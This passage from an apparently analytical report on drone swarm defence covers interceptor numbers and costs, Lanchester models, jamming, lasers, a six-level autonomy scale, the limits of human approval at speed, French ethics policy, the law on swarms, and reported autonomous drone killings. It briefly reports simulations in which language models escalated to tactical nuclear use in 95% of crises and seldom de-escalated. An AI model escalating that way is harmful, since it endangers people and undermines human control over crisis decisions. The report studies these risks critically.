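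The Fury makes more sense against faster targets. At 700 km/h, it is at least 1.5 times as fast as drones flying at up to 467 km/h. Chigot and Langlois-Berthelot mention jet-powered versions of the Shahed and FPV drones that reach 500 km/h. Even the Fury would fall slightly short of the 1.5 threshold against a target at that speed. Its speed would also help when a drone is detected late, as in the example with only 500 metres left to fly.

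### How many interceptors a defender needs

Suppose ten drones attack, each interceptor has a 60% chance of stopping its target, and every attempt is independent. These figures are again this report's own. If the defender sends *k* interceptors at each drone, the chance that a given drone survives them all is 0.4 to the power *k*, and the chance of stopping all ten is:

(1 − 0.4^k)^10

With one interceptor per drone, the chance of stopping all ten drones is 0.6%. With four per drone it is 77%, and with five per drone, or 50 interceptors in total, it reaches 90%.

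That assumes the defender launches all 50 without waiting to see which ones hit. If the defender has time to watch each attempt and send another interceptor only after a miss, a shared stock of 21 gives a 91% chance. The best argument for speed is probably that faster interceptors could reduce the number a defender has to buy, because a 40-second chase leaves time for a second attempt and a 200-second chase may not.

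Independence is a strong assumption, since at Biscarrosse the same storm affected every interceptor. If there is a 10% chance of some condition that defeats all the interceptors at once, even an unlimited supply can't raise the chance of a perfect defence above 90%. Adding a different kind of defence can help with such a shared weakness.

BlackSoft's SIM-LANCH approaches the question of numbers through equations that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War. Let *x* be the number of blue defenders and *y* the number of red attackers. Each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

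dx/dt = −b y  and  dy/dt = −a x

Here *a* is the rate at which one blue unit destroys red units, and *b* is the rate at which one red unit destroys blue units. Under Lanchester's square law, blue wins if a × x₀² > b × y₀², where x₀ and y₀ are the starting numbers of blue and red units. If the two sides are equally effective and 50 units face 40, the larger side wins with 30 units left, because 50² − 40² = 30².

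The square law favours adding interceptors over making each one more lethal. It multiplies lethality, *a*, by the square of the number of interceptors, so doubling the number is worth as much as making each one four times as lethal. BlackSoft nonetheless calls the law "the doctrinal case for hypervelocity", on the grounds that a faster interceptor is more lethal. A buyer who relied on the law would choose the Fury over a cheaper drone only if it was more lethal by a factor greater than the square of the price ratio.

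The equations are also a poor fit for interceptors that work only once. Lanchester's units keep shooting until the enemy destroys them, whereas in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense* a successful interceptor is destroyed along with its target. Three interceptors can therefore stop at most three drones, however lethal they are. Attacking drones also usually head for a site without shooting at the interceptors, which makes *b* zero. Under the square law, Blue then wins with any starting force, even one interceptor against 1,000 drones, because the equations include no deadline and no limit on how many targets one unit can destroy.

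BlackSoft says SIM-LANCH uses "Bracken–Lanchester" models, presumably named after Jerome Bracken, an American analyst who fitted a more flexible version of Lanchester's equations to a Second World War campaign. Its public demonstration, however, uses the plain square law. SIM-STOCH looks like the better tool for this problem because it can follow each interceptor separately. An interceptor that could disable one drone and fly on to the next would bring the battle closer to Lanchester's assumptions.

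### Interceptors, jamming, guns and lasers

Whether a defender can afford five interceptors per drone depends on the price of each interceptor. At the Ukrainian price of about $1,000 each, the 50 interceptors in the example would cost $50,000, against $200,000 to $500,000 for ten Shaheds. Ten Patriot missiles would cost more than $50 million, based on TWZ's figure of over $5 million apiece. For five interceptors to cost less than one $20,000 Shahed, each has to cost under $4,000. A defender may reasonably pay more than that to protect a power station, but not night after night against hundreds of drones.

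BlackSoft says rival interceptor drones cost $100,000 to $500,000 a shot, citing the American Coyote and Roadrunner. It leaves the $1,000 Ukrainian interceptors out of that comparison, though it praises Ukraine's approach elsewhere. It gives no price for the Fury, so outsiders cannot check whether the Fury meets the company's own standard of using the cheapest adequate weapon for each threat.

Jamming can affect many drones at once without using up ammunition. Chigot and Langlois-Berthelot report that in some operations jamming, lost connections and degraded satellite navigation accounted for more than 30% of the drones deployed. But Ifri notes that drones can avoid radio jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable or navigating by computer vision. CSDS (2026), a research centre in Brussels, points out that a Shahed needs no link to its operator in flight. The operator therefore can't redirect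 it, but jammers can still interfere with its satellite navigation. BlackSoft is right that jamming leaves a gap, which interceptors that physically hit drones can partly fill.

Guns work against drones unaffected by jamming, but they have a short range. A gun that can hit targets up to 1 km away has 20 seconds to stop a drone approaching at 50 metres per second, and if several drones arrive together, it must divide that time among them. Interceptors can engage the drones further out and from several launch sites.

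Lasers could suit large raids because each shot uses electricity instead of a missile. BlackSoft concedes that no other weapon can match directed energy on cost per shot, but objects that lasers depend on the weather and a clear line of sight. Theatrum Belli thinks lasers could be a more durable answer than electronic countermeasures if engineers can solve the remaining technical problems. BlackSoft claims its own interceptor works in any weather but publishes no trial results to support this, and the storm at Biscarrosse stopped all but one of the interceptors there.

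France is buying several of these defences together, in an effort that combines jamming, lasers, 20 mm guns and interceptor drones (Boero, 2026, *Lasers, intercepteurs, canon de 20 mm… la France muscle fort sa lutte*). The Gobi Zephyr carries no explosive and destroys its target by ramming it, after a human has approved the attack. Its speed, half the Fury's maximum, is well above BlackSoft's threshold for intercepting a propeller-driven Shahed but well below the threshold for the fastest drones now flying in Ukraine.

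## Six levels of autonomy and whether humans can keep command at speed

Berthier's scale of automation sorts armed systems by which tasks a person still performs, such as giving the approval that the Gobi Zephyr needs before it strikes. He writes that he proposed the scale in *Revue Défense Nationale* in 2018, but his footnote cites the journal's May 2019 issue. He may have devised the levels a year before the article appeared.

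| Level | Who moves the system | Who finds the target | Who decides to fire | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Operator, by remote control | Operator, using the system's sensors | Operator | Operator |
| L1 | System, copying the operator's movements | Operator, whose sights are linked to the system's | Operator; the system fires only when the operator does, at the same target | Operator, by not firing |
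| L2 | System, following the operator's route plan | System suggests targets and the operator chooses | Operator approves | Operator, by refusing approval |
| L3 | System | System | Operator approves | Operator, by refusing approval |
| L4 | System | System | System | Supervisor, by switching it off or taking control |
| L5 | System | System | System | Nobody, short of destroying it |

Berthier mentions switching a system off only at L4 and L5, so the last column is an inference for L0 to L3. At those lower levels, a human in the loop fires or approves each shot. At L4, a human on the loop supervises a system that acts by itself. At L5, no human is in or on the loop.

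Berthier puts Marker, a Russian ground robot, at L1, along with robots that follow a leader. He thinks L2 and L3 could be used on land, in the air and at sea, and that L4 could suit anti-submarine operations in wartime. He compares L5 to the Terminator and sees very little military use for it. He gives no reason, but an obvious one is that commanders could not call off an L5 weapon if their plans changed or a ceasefire began.

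The anti-submarine example shows how easily L4 can turn into L5. Berthier notes that undersea robots need a high degree of autonomy. Radio waves barely travel through seawater, so a supervisor on a ship may have no quick way to reach them. An L4 robot that can't receive the order to stop is in effect at L5 until contact returns. Jamming can do the same to a drone. Designers could program drones to break off an attack when they lose contact, but an enemy could then defeat them just by jamming the link.

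### The argument from speed

The case for moving up the scale has three steps:

1. Swarm attacks can move too fast for people to react.
2. A defence that waits for a person to approve each shot can't stop enough of the drones.
3. Armies looking for a defence therefore move towards autonomy.

Berthier states the first step when discussing a super swarm attack on a naval force. He states the third step at the end of his 2022 article, where he writes that the search for countermeasures to super swarms is speeding up the race towards robots and autonomy. The article doesn't state the second step, but Moudden, an information systems engineer, does in the opinion essay *Tuer sans décider* (2026), arguing that where speed decides the outcome, requiring a person to approve each shot becomes a tactical disadvantage. Moudden adds that armies can move towards autonomy without wanting it, because each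 fears that its rivals will adopt it first.

Berthier does not say that armies should join the race he describes, but his company would benefit from demand for fast defences. The company says it keeps a human on the loop. The article does not explain how commanders could follow and direct such a fight. It describes only two controls, sending a swarm to an area and steering its leaders, and these suit an attacker with time to plan better than a defender with seconds to respond.

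### How many shots a person can approve

Whether the second step holds depends on how many shots an operator can approve before the drones arrive. The figures here are this report's own, not Berthier's. Suppose a radar detects drones 2 km from a base, flying towards it at 50 metres per second. They arrive in 40 seconds. If an L3 operator needs five seconds to examine each target and approve a shot, the operator can approve eight shots. Drones flying at 200 metres per second arrive in ten seconds, which leaves time for two. Both counts overstate what the operator could do, because the last approval comes just as the drones arrive.

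More generally:

approvals = operators × detection distance / (drone speed × time per approval)

A defender can improve any of these except the drones' speed. If the radar detects the slower drones at 10 km, one operator has time for 40 approvals and five operators have time for 200. That is more than enough against the swarms used in Ukraine, which usually have three drones. Approving one shot at each of the 10,000 drones in Berthier's carrier scenario would take 250 operators, who would also have to avoid choosing the same targets. So the second step is sound for enormous attacks and for fast drones that the defender detects late, but it doesn't show that approving each shot is already impractical everywhere.

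At L4 the defence no longer has to wait. If it fires once a second, it takes 40 shots before the slower drones arrive. At five seconds per check, the supervisor can examine eight of them in that time. If one shot is aimed at the wrong object and the supervisor chooses which shots to check at random, there is only a 20% chance that the eight will include it, and the weapon may already have fired by then. Against the faster drones, the supervisor has ten seconds to notice the error, understand it and switch the system off.

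How serious a mistake is depends on what else is in the sky. Firing at a decoy wastes an interceptor, but firing at a rescue helicopter could kill its crew. L4 is therefore easier to justify over an empty stretch of sea than near an airport.

### Whether approval amounts to control

Five seconds may be too short for meaningful approval. De Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *L’Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, argues that a human in the loop may keep only "residual control", in practice a veto. Operators see that a machine has processed more data than they could, and they often don't know which data led it to a target, so they tend to accept its recommendation. This is called automation bias. Her main example is Lavender, an Israeli targeting program that left operators a few tens of seconds to validate each target.

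At 20 seconds per approval, the operator in the example above could authorize two shots at the slower drones and none at the faster ones. The comparison is imperfect, since it is much harder to judge whether a particular person is a legitimate target than whether an object flying at a base is a drone. But when an operator approves everything, a nominally L3 system is choosing the targets and the timing, as it would at L4.

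De Roucy-Rochegonde also describes the US-Israeli campaign against Iran in February and March 2026, in which forces using the Maven Smart System, an AI-assisted targeting program, struck more than 900 targets in twelve hours. They hit one target every 48 seconds on average, though several teams may have worked in parallel. On the first day, bombing hit a primary school in Minab and killed 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. Amnesty International blamed outdated intelligence, which no AI program had flagged. The case shows that formal human approval is a weak safeguard if nobody has time to check the information behind a target. It doesn't prove that automation was responsible, because outdated intelligence can cause the same disaster without AI.

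Her argument supports the second step of the case for autonomy, because she writes that whoever pauses to consult a human in a race of speed is at a disadvantage. But she treats this as a danger. If two equally equipped powers automate their responses, each reaction could trigger another before leaders can calm the crisis. She cites Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who put three language models through 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and tried to de-escalate after only 18% of enemy strikes. These simulations are weak evidence about drone defence, because software that steers interceptors doesn't make strategic choices of this kind.

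Lambert, a researcher at the University of Namur and CReC, accepts the first step, since he links high-intensity combat to threats that people can't cope with. But he doubts that autonomous defences would solve the problem, because two large groups of interacting machines could behave in ways that neither side intended. Small disturbances can grow through positive feedback, with each reaction provoking a larger one. Berthier gives a similar warning about autonomous systems that "get into resonance".

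As a rough illustration, if each side's system responded to every launch with an average of 1.5 launches of its own, one launch would grow to about 58 after ten rounds. If each launch provoked only half a launch on average, the exchange would soon die out. Engineers testing one system alone could not know which would happen, because the result also depends on the enemy's software.

Lambert concludes that an army must either give up these systems and endanger its security, or use them and risk losing control. He looks for a solution mainly in diplomacy, including an international network to detect threats, loosely modelled on the organisation that monitors nuclear tests. But autonomy would be harder to detect than a nuclear explosion because, as Moudden points out, a weapon looks the same from outside whether a person or a few lines of code chose its target.

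### Setting the limits before the fight

Lambert accepts autonomous robots that are purely defensive and protect people and installations, provided that their freedom of action stays within limits that reflect military and political intentions. They can be linked to a human authority directly or through a carefully designed division of work between people and machines.

French policy develops this idea in more detail. In its *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021), the defence ethics committee endorsed the government's earlier decision to renounce the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and also opposed making or exporting them. It argued that such weapons would break the chain of command and that there was no assurance they would respect the laws of war. It still wanted France to continue research, partly so that French forces could defeat an enemy's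 autonomous weapons without using their own.

The committee defines a fully autonomous weapon differently from Berthier, as one that can change its own operating rules beyond the limits its commanders set and can decide to act without their assessment of the situation. The committee accepts weapons that identify, intercept and engage targets by themselves if a commander has assigned those tasks for a limited area and time, so its position does not rule out L4.

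The status of L5 is less clear. The committee recommends emergency off switches only where appropriate, so a weapon with fixed rules would not automatically be ruled out for lacking one. But the committee also says that commanders must never give up assessing and reporting on the situation, and that they alone may change or cancel a mission. It is hard to see how they could do either with a weapon they can't reach.

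The same distinction matters for Pendragon, a French project that de Roucy-Rochegonde says should give the army its first robotic combat unit by summer 2027. The unit will have about 15 ground robots and 60 drones capable of missions "in total autonomy". Such missions need not breach the refusal if commanders define each one and the robots can't go beyond it.

Limits set in advance are the best reply to the second step of the speed argument, because they let a person authorise many shots with one decision. In the 40-second example, a commander could decide an hour beforehand that the defence may fire at anything within 2 km that approaches at more than 30 metres per second without a friendly identification signal. That decision would cover all 40 shots, but it would also allow the defence to fire on a rescue helicopter whose transponder had failed.

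An enemy could also exploit the limits by slowing its drones to 25 metres per second, which would put them outside this rule. The committee says the chain of command must explicitly approve any new set of limits, however urgent the situation. The slower drones would take 80 seconds to cover 2 km, which might be enough time to approve a simple change that staff had prepared earlier, but not to write a new rule.

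COHESION, a demonstration system from the French defence company Thales, lets operators set a drone swarm's level of autonomy for each phase of a mission. According to the company's announcement, reproduced in Theatrum Belli's *Thales démontre sa capacité à déployer des essaims de drones*, the drones can share information about targets and coordinate their tactics without a permanent link to a control station. Thales says that people remain in charge of the most critical decisions.

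With adjustable autonomy, operators could keep a swarm at L3 while it has time to wait for approval and move it to L4 only when an attack threatens to overwhelm it. But they need a link to the swarm to make the change, and if an enemy jams that link first, the drones have to follow the instructions they already have. Thales doesn't say how quickly operators can change levels or how many drones took part in the demonstration, so the announcement is evidence that the function exists, but not that it works under attack.

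### The law on swarms

Existing law requires states to examine new weapons before using them. Lambert cites Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. He also cites the Martens clause, which keeps people under the protection of "principles of humanity" and public conscience where no treaty covers a case.

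Cuer (2026), in *Du drone à l’essaim*, asks how the laws of war apply to a swarm that is both a means and a method of combat. The drones are the means, and their coordination is part of the method. A legal review of a single drone would therefore not cover how the swarm coordinates. Reviewers would also need to test how the swarm chooses and divides its targets, and how it behaves after losing drones or contact with its operators. A software update could change the results of these tests even if the hardware stayed the same.

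Cuer opens with a reconstruction of a Ukrainian attack on a Russian air base in June 2025. About 20 drones took off from a container near the base and hit nearly ten aircraft, while operators coordinated the attack from a bunker about 1,900 km away. The attackers chose the time and place, and their targets were parked. The speed argument is much weaker here, so an army that needs L4 to defend a ship can't use the same reasoning to justify L4 for its attacks.

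Someone must also be legally responsible for a mistake. EGE, a French school of economic warfare, notes that a robot has no legal personality, so responsibility has to lie with the state, the soldier, the manufacturer or whoever certified the machine. Moudden fears that each could blame another. The engineer could say they didn't foresee the situation, and the commander could say they didn't know which targets the weapon would choose. Written limits would help because investigators could establish who approved them and whether the weapon stayed within them. But they wouldn't settle who was to blame if a weapon followed reasonable limits and still killed the wrong person.

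### Reported killings without human approval

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier, according to New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar to attack whatever they found. The quadcopters had no video feed or other link to an operator. Piloted drones later inspected the area, and the reported losses were "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

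The account rests on Kokhanovskyy's word. Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that Kokhanovskyy's own company sent the piloted drones, and that Ukrainian military officials didn't answer New Scientist's questions about the test. Finding bodies and a wrecked truck afterwards doesn't show which weapon hit them, especially on an active front. Kokhanovskyy also has a stake in autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says that he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and that he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that would need a person only at the last step.

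If the account is accurate, the drones were at L5, since nobody could call them back. That would count against Berthier's view that armed forces have almost no use for this level, but only weakly, because Kokhanovskyy described a single test that his company has not repeated. The test may not have been the first of its kind. Moudden recalls a UN report that a Turkish-made munition may have attacked fighters in Libya in 2020 without a link to its operator. The manufacturer denied that the munition chose its own targets, and nobody has settled the question.

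Physical evidence supports a more recent Russian case. *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026) describes a small drone that crashed into a wall on 6 July 2026 while heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators believe that Russian forces programmed the approximate destination and that AI then picked the final target, such as a propane tank. They examined Nvidia chips and unencrypted images and code from unexploded drones. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia inflicted without a human in the loop.

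The investigators work for one side in the war, but they have recovered hardware and code, evidence that Kokhanovskyy's account lacks. The code is more important than the hardware because Nvidia says its chips have many uses. The AI doesn't seem to have selected the three victims, who died because the drone missed.

Neither case fits the speed argument, because the drones were attacking and no incoming swarm forced anyone to act within seconds. A more likely reason for using autonomy is that it lets a drone finish its attack when an enemy jams the link to its pilot. In both accounts, people set limits beforehand by choosing an area or a destination. An order to destroy everything in an area also sets a limit, but it doesn't protect a civilian or a surrendering soldier inside it.
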